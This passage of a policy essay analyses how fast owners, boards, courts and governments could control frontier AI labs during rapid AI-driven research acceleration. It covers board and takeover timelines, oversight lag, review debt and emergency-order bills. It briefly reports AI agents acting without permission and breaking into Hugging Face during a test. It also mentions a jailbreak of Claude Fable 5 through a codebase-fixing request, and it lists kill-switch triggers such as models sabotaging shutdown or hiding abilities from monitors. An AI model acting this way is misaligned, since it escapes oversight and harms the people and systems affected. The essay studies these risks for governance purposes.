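In a paper published on 15 September, Cunningham and colleagues use existing data to calculate that one extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents came out is 9%, but they think it has been rising. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Cunningham and a coauthor, Whitfill, also worked on, that each point now brings a larger gain than before, so 9% may already be too low.

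An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half, and further progress would depend on the other process. Similarly, experiments may have to wait for chips, or agents may have to wait for a person with good judgement about what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but much more slowly elsewhere.

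OpenAI's data on its own agents fits the slower view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real tasks that these agents complete 80% of the time. It grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario or benchmark trends had implied. Naam and METR could both be right if models are improving faster on tests than in everyday research. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable detail.

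Waiting for clearer evidence may not be safe. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), small improvements could start to compound before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress could also happen without this compounding.

### How long the steps take

The table gives a fast and a slow case for each step from shareholder votes to operational command of a model. The times for hiring and getting access are guesses.

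| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Replace directors | 20 to 30 days, by written consent | Up to 13 months, at the next annual meeting |
| Name a chief executive | One day | A few weeks, if staff or directors fight the choice |
| Replace staff | 8 days to dismiss half of them | Several months to hire specialists |
| Obtain access to the model | A few hours, with a willing administrator | Weeks or longer, if the people with access refuse |
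| Get a court ruling | A few days, for a temporary order | Three months for a fast trial, a year or more otherwise |

The 20 days come from a federal rule on listed companies. If a majority holder acts by written consent, the company must send the other voting shareholders an information statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect. It usually has to file a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission ten days before sending the statement. Meta's charter allows written consent as long as Class B stock carries most of the votes. Alphabet doesn't allow it, so Larry Page and Sergey Brin would need a shareholder meeting, with similar notice. At SpaceX, only Class B holders vote on the five Class B directors. Elon Musk could arguably replace those five at once, since the rule protects shareholders entitled to vote on the change.

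Naming a chief executive is the fastest step, because directors who agree can sign a resolution the same day. The fight over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI added four days. The eight-day estimate for replacing staff is based on Musk's layoffs at Twitter, but he didn't need to find several hundred people who could train a frontier model.

Courts can move quickly when they have to. Twitter sued Musk on 12 July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, and the Delaware Court of Chancery scheduled the trial for 17 October, 97 days later. Musk completed the deal before the trial began. But in the Westech case, more than a year passed between John Gorman's attempt to dismiss the chief executive and the ruling that the attempt had failed.

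### What a delay costs

If research runs *s* times as fast as it used to, a delay of *d* days allows as much progress as *s* × *d* days did at the old pace. At ten times the old speed, a 20-day delay allows 200 days' worth of progress. The table uses a speed of 2, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and speeds of 10 and 30 for a rapid takeoff.

| Delay | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
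|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chief executive (1 day) | 2 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Dismissing half the staff (8 days) | 16 days | 80 days | 240 days |
| Replacing directors by written consent (20 days) | 40 days | 200 days | 1.6 years |
| Waiting for a quarterly board meeting (91 days) | 182 days | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Fast trial (97 days) | 194 days | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| Buying a listed company (185 days) | 1 year | 5.1 years | 15 years |

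The last row is the time between Musk's agreement to buy Twitter in April 2022 and the completion of the deal in October.

The calculation assumes a constant speed, but if research speeds up during the delay, the company makes more progress. Suppose research starts at twice the old pace and doubles its speed every 60 days. After 120 days the company has made about 519 days of old-pace progress, compared with 240 at a constant twofold speed. Shortages of chips or ideas would eventually slow research down, so the largest numbers in the table are less believable than the others. Davidson and Houlden think even ten years of progress in one year is unlikely.

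A fight over control can slow research. If half the staff stop work to sign letters, or nobody knows whose approval counts, *s* falls until somebody wins. The slowdown would be smaller at a company where agents carried on with the work they already had. The people who last gave those agents instructions would then influence much of the research done during the fight.

### Who would have to start at the top of the chain

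As chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk could skip the slowest steps. How quickly their decisions take effect depends on staff, agents and computers, and automation is likely to speed this up.

A faster takeoff would also widen the gap between Zuckerberg's position and Musk's. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he would need 20 to 30 days to replace them by written consent. At tenfold speed, the interim chief executive could oversee 200 to 300 days' worth of progress in that time. That might be enough to finish a model that Zuckerberg opposed, or to publish weights that he couldn't withdraw. Musk would not face this delay, because he can veto his own dismissal.

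A rapid takeoff would favor Alphabet's current managers. If Sundar Pichai and the independent directors refused a request from Page and Brin about Gemini, the founders would need weeks to call a shareholder meeting and replace the board. They could act the same day through the board's executive committee if the board has given it enough authority. In a takeoff, the committee's written powers could matter more than the founders' 52.7% of the votes.

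Suppose an heir who succeeds a founder as trustee takes 30 days to establish his authority, 20 more to replace the directors and another 30 to find a chief executive who understands the work. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, those 80 days would bring about 2.2 years of progress at the old pace. A buyer would need even longer, because shareholders have to approve the sale and competition authorities may review it. By the time either took charge, the models they had planned to control might be several generations out of date.

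Votes can work faster than these times suggest, because directors who expect to lose their seats may give in after a phone call. The notice period matters only if they would rather be removed than give in. But a takeoff gives them more reason to hold out. If progress ran thirty times faster, a director who resisted a founder for 20 days could influence more than a year and a half of progress at the normal rate before leaving.

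### Courts and other shareholders

Other shareholders have the slowest tools. Under the federal rules, they must usually submit a ballot proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of last year's proxy statement. Alphabet sent out its 2026 proxy statement on about 24 April, so the next deadline is around Christmas. If the 2027 meeting is again in early June, a proposal submitted at the deadline would go to a vote more than five months later. At tenfold speed, that is about four and a half years of progress, and the result wouldn't normally bind the board.

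Investors can sell at any time, but selling doesn't change who has the votes. They can also sue, but first they have to learn what the company is doing, and in Delaware they often ask for its records before filing. The company has five business days to answer before investors can ask a court to order it to comply. If progress is ten times faster than normal, that week brings more than two months of progress at the normal rate.

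A judge can issue a temporary order stopping something within days, without deciding who is right. A promise that is easy to check is therefore much more useful than a general duty. If a contract forbade Meta to release a model without a named evaluator's signature, the judge would only need to check for the signature. A claim that the directors had been careless would require experts and documents and take months, and the model would probably be obsolete before the judge ruled.

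### What directors and owners learn, and when

The ability to replace managers quickly is of little use to an owner who doesn't know anything is wrong. Directors of large companies typically meet four to eight times a year. Between meetings they can ask for company records, which shareholders can do only in much narrower circumstances, but they have to know what to ask for. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that boards depend on executives for information as governments depend on laboratories, and that at each level the people with the information may have more reason to proceed than to pause.

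Shareholders wait even longer. A large listed company has 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its report, so investors may not learn until 10 May about something that happened on 1 January. The company doesn't have to disclose in the report which models it trained.

Outsiders were late to learn how fast even Anthropic was moving. Its public risk report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less sure. The private version's central estimate was a speedup just under twofold, and it called a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

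According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic told prospective investors on 2 November, in a filing for its public offering, that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment* three days later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already met this definition.

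The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers therefore learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old pace, 113 days brings as much progress as 226 days did before. At ten times the old pace, it would bring as much as about three years did.

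Testing only the public models would have missed part of the acceleration, because some of it appears only in unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. When METR included those models, the estimated speed-up rose to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported with a recent model, Haiku 5.5.

Most of METR's evidence is hidden because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but the removals leave investors and lawmakers relying on METR's judgement.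 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that some critics doubt whether METR can be a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety also fell out of the assessment's scope partway through.

More information doesn't help if the analysis is poor. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey. A director with no technical background might not have noticed either problem.

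Owners who work at the company learn about its progress sooner. Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027* in the newsletter therandomarchivist. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors. Brin explained that Google's researchers and models were working together on the next versions. Two weeks later, Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. Brin may therefore have known two weeks before most other shareholders, and probably in far more detail.

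Even the people in charge of the work can be slow to understand it. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what their agents had been doing without permission in 2026. If progress had been ten times faster, those two months would have brought about 20 months' worth of progress at the original pace.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, for each new generation of model, companies publish how long it took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. The team would have to find out what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained. An independent body would set the scope of the review before it began, so that nobody could narrow it later to meet a deadline.

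Suppose a model takes 120 days to build and 60 days to check. If AI makes building ten times faster and leaves checking unchanged, the company finishes a new model every 12 days. By the time reviewers finish checking one model, the company has built five more. Making review three times faster would cut it to 20 days, still longer than the 12 days needed to build. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the unanswered questions a company carries from one model into the next. They want each company to state in advance which questions it must settle before taking the next major step.

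A company could easily manipulate the two numbers by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. The proposal would therefore eventually have an outside supervisor time both steps and inspect the raw records. The length of a review also doesn't show how good it is, so the comparison can show whether checking is falling behind but not whether a model is safe. Checking can take longer than training if the company is willing to wait.

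Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar measure for problems that arise while agents are working. It is the total time from an agent's action to a monitor's warning, then to a person's review, and finally to a fix. Anthropic says its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work. At tenfold speed, a week is 70 days of progress. Pistillo and colleagues would also plant deliberate flaws in the agents' work and publish the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff who check luggage.

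Directors could use these numbers to decide how often to meet. If a company built a new model every 12 days, it would finish seven between quarterly board meetings.

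## When a government overrides the owner

A government can sometimes stop a model in an evening, while directors can go three months between meetings. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and Anthropic began disabling both models for everyone the same day.

A government can override a company's owner in four ways. It can forbid the company to release or use a model, force it to supply one, cut off something it needs, or take over its management, which is the only one of the four that affects the owner's votes.

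| Power | Example of a legal basis | Case | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid a release or use | US export controls | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Same day |
| Force supply | Defense Production Act | General Motors' ventilators, 2020 | 12 days from order to contract |
| Cut off an input | US export controls | Nvidia's H20 chips for China, 2025 | Immediate for new shipments |
| Take over management | A law passed for the purpose | British Steel, 2025 | One day |

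### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limit its hacking abilities, and gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. The Commerce Department's order came in a private letter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company disabled the models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality.

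The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and didn't explain the government's concern in detail, according to Anthropic's account in Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Anthropic understood that officials believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied but disagreed, saying that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models had the same ability without a jailbreak.

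*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says CNN learned that the report of the jailbreak had come from Amazon. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, one of its main suppliers of computing, and a developer of its own models. Its researchers may have been right about the jailbreak, but the government relied on a company with several commercial interests at stake.

Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that usually applies to government agencies. The legal basis for the controls was still open to doubt, because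 people who use a model online never receive its weights, and it's debatable whether giving them access counts as an export.

The same letter could have gone to Meta or SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg's or Elon Musk's votes would have made no difference to it. But the letter only restricted access by foreign nationals. American employees could have kept using the model internally, including to build its successor.

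The order also affected OpenAI, which hadn't received one. The White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, though it objected to making this the normal procedure. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models, as Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* explains, but after the letter a company would have had more reason to treat a request as an instruction.

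### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a more detailed law and a slower procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the EU market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around $6 billion.

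The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation. Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took nearly two years to investigate Musk's social network X before fining it €120 million in December 2025. National regulators can be much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there almost at once and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

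The AI Act also mainly covers models on the European market. It generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on that market, and it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission could therefore make Meta withdraw Muse from Europe, but it probably couldn't stop Meta from using an unreleased successor for research in California.

### Emergency orders that exist only on paper

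Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would let the US government stop a dangerous model under rules written for the purpose. Neither had become law by late November.

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, such as a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths through conduct nobody intended. The Secretary could first have the company limit access or reduce the model's computing power, and could go as far as ordering a full shutdown. The company's employees would carry out the order, and inspectors could check afterwards. Officials would have no switch of their own and no access to the company's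 servers.

The bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model. The bill also requires that the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model might not be covered during the months when people know least about it.

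*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, goes further because it covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any of these on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the same office defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct by a model. The law would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

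An order could apply to particular people, so the Secretary could in principle forbid Musk to use an unreleased Grok model while SpaceX's engineers continued to test it. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by distilling the model into a smaller one.

A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If each side used all its time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. No court could review the provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose 45 days without a judge considering whether the risk was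 real. If its research was running at ten times the old speed, it would lose as much progress as it used to make in 450 days, while its competitors carried on.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received, because the Commerce Department could give a different reason, such as restricting foreign access to hacking tools.

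Critics disagree about whether such powers come too early or too late. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. He also told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, which supports his point about speed. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. In a rapid takeoff, Fathom's objection would be more serious than Thierer's, because a risk could go from distant to imminent between two inspections.

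### Forcing a company to supply a model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. On 27 March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients, and by 8 April the company had a contract for 30,000. But General Motors had already been preparing to make them, so the case is weak evidence of how the Act would work on an unwilling company.

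The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel a sale if the company didn't agree by 27 February. Anthropic let the deadline pass, and Hegseth didn't carry out the threat. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in March Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products.

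Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) overstates the ruling's finality by reporting that a judge "tossed" the Pentagon's directive. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different statute. At the end of June, Ghaffary and Eastland described the lawsuit as still under way.

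The rules for priority orders are one reason it's hard to compel the supply of a model. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without its restrictions. A supplier may also refuse to hand over something it makes only for its own use, if it hasn't sold any in the past two years. That would protect an unreleased model unless the department issued a special direction. Even with such a direction, the government would need engineers to adapt the model, and they could resign.

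At SpaceX or Meta, one person could settle a dispute like this by agreeing to the government's terms, and the government would need to use compulsion only if that person refused. Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for Grok a few days before Anthropic's deadline.

### Cutting off chips, power or data

A government can leave a model alone and withhold something its developer needs, such as chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and Chinese AI companies lost their best legal source of new chips. The Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, and the department relented that summer.

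The same is true of electricity. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, with some exemptions. A pause on approvals delays sites waiting for a connection but doesn't switch off running ones, and a company with enough money can build in another state. Grid operators have less power over SpaceX than over most companies because it generates nearly all the electricity for its COLOSSUS sites, but it needs air-pollution permits for the gas turbines. In 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, granted one for 15 turbines in Memphis. A county official can therefore delay Grok's development more directly than a pension fund with billions of dollars in SpaceX stock.

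Regulators can also cut off training data. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, though Grok stayed online.

Like a chip supplier's refusal to sell, these measures mainly slow the next model. They must also serve the purpose for which the law created them. An official who refused a turbine permit because he distrusted Grok's owner would probably lose in court.

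### Taking over the company

Under US law, a president normally needs authorisation from Congress to run a private company. On 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unconstitutional on 2 June, 55 days later, because no statute had authorised it.

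Congress has given a regulator this kind of power before. In July 2008 it created one for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that could take over all the rights of their shareholders, directors and officers, and the regulator did so 38 days after the law took effect. Even a founder with 82% of the votes could not have used them. No agency has this power over AI companies, and neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would create it. Nationalisation has been predicted more than proposed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that the US government would have some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028.

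A legislature can act faster in an emergency. On Saturday 12 April 2025, after British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had planned to close the blast furnaces, the British Parliament met specially and passed a law that let ministers direct how the company used its plant, though Jingye kept its shares. Ministers needed the furnaces to stay lit, and the workers were glad to help, but an AI company's researchers might be less willing to carry out a government's orders.

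The Dutch government had more trouble with Nexperia, a chipmaker whose parent company is Chinese. The government took powers over the company's decisions on 30 September 2025. A week later, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put almost all the shares under an independent administrator, so the owner lost both its votes and its chosen manager. But most of Nexperia's chips go through a factory in China. The Chinese operation told its staff to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters, China restricted exports, and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. An AI company with data centres and staff in several countries could split in the same way, and each side might have a copy of the weights.

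Governments can also buy shares in a company. According to Reason, the federal government has been taking stakes in technology companies, and in August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel. Buying stock would achieve little at a company with high-vote shares. Even if the government bought every Class A share of Meta, it would have only about 39% of the votes.

### Whom an order binds

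The Commission's fines and the Kill Switch Act's penalties fall on the company. The Act's penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. By comparison, SpaceX spent about $178 million a day on AI infrastructure and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. If Meta paid the maximum, Zuckerberg's share of the loss would be about $2.7 million a day, because he owns only 13.5% of the stock. An owner who thought he was weeks away from a decisive lead might accept that loss.

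Personal liability makes an order harder to ignore. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and helped to break it. Each of them could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed or induced someone else to violate one, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The export-control law behind the Fable 5 letter already allows prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who wilfully violate it.

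A founder who is chief executive, like Zuckerberg or Musk, would be the easiest to prosecute because he would be giving the instructions. Larry Page and Sergey Brin would be less directly involved. They could vote to replace directors who were complying with a government order, but the vote wouldn't in itself violate the order. A prosecutor would have to prove that they replaced the directors to bring about a violation.

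An engineer would also have a strong reason to refuse, because obeying could mean prison. In the threshold model of a staff revolt, that risk makes each engineer less willing to obey, and nobody needs to wait for colleagues to act first. AI agents don't fear prison, so if they did the work, the threat of prosecution would deter only the few people who instructed them.

No order can bind people the government can't reach, such as strangers abroad who have already downloaded a model's published weights.

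### What the government knows, and whose side it takes

Officials can act within hours only if they know there is something to stop, and companies' disclosures about their internal use of AI are patchy and voluntary. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the reports accompanying new models cover each model at its public release, so they leave out how the company uses agents to build the next one. Even if Congress created emergency orders, they think these gaps could prevent governments from using them properly. They want a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set common rules for reporting.

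The FRONTIER Act would also help by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their records at any time. The verifier would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a short time by government standards, but if progress sped up tenfold, 30 days' worth could happen before the Secretary was told. The company would still run the systems being checked, and it would pay the verifier.

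The government may also depend on the owner. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Musk, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the spacecraft NASA uses to send astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Trump did not carry out his threat either. A president who needed both SpaceX's rockets and Grok would have more to lose by issuing an emergency order.

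On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder could replace any committee member who obstructed him.

No binding law had followed by late November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as waiting for a hearing in September. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards that would require independent audits before a company could release the most dangerous models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic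 leadership in January, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, but the office had not released the text when Broadband Breakfast reported on it a week later.

Even if both bills passed, they would mostly cover models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend, or that help people build weapons. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model that followed its owner's instructions to help him gain power over other people would not be evading his control, so an emergency order might have no legal basis unless the plan involved something like a cyberattack. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Act would offer even less protection if the owner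 and the government were working together.
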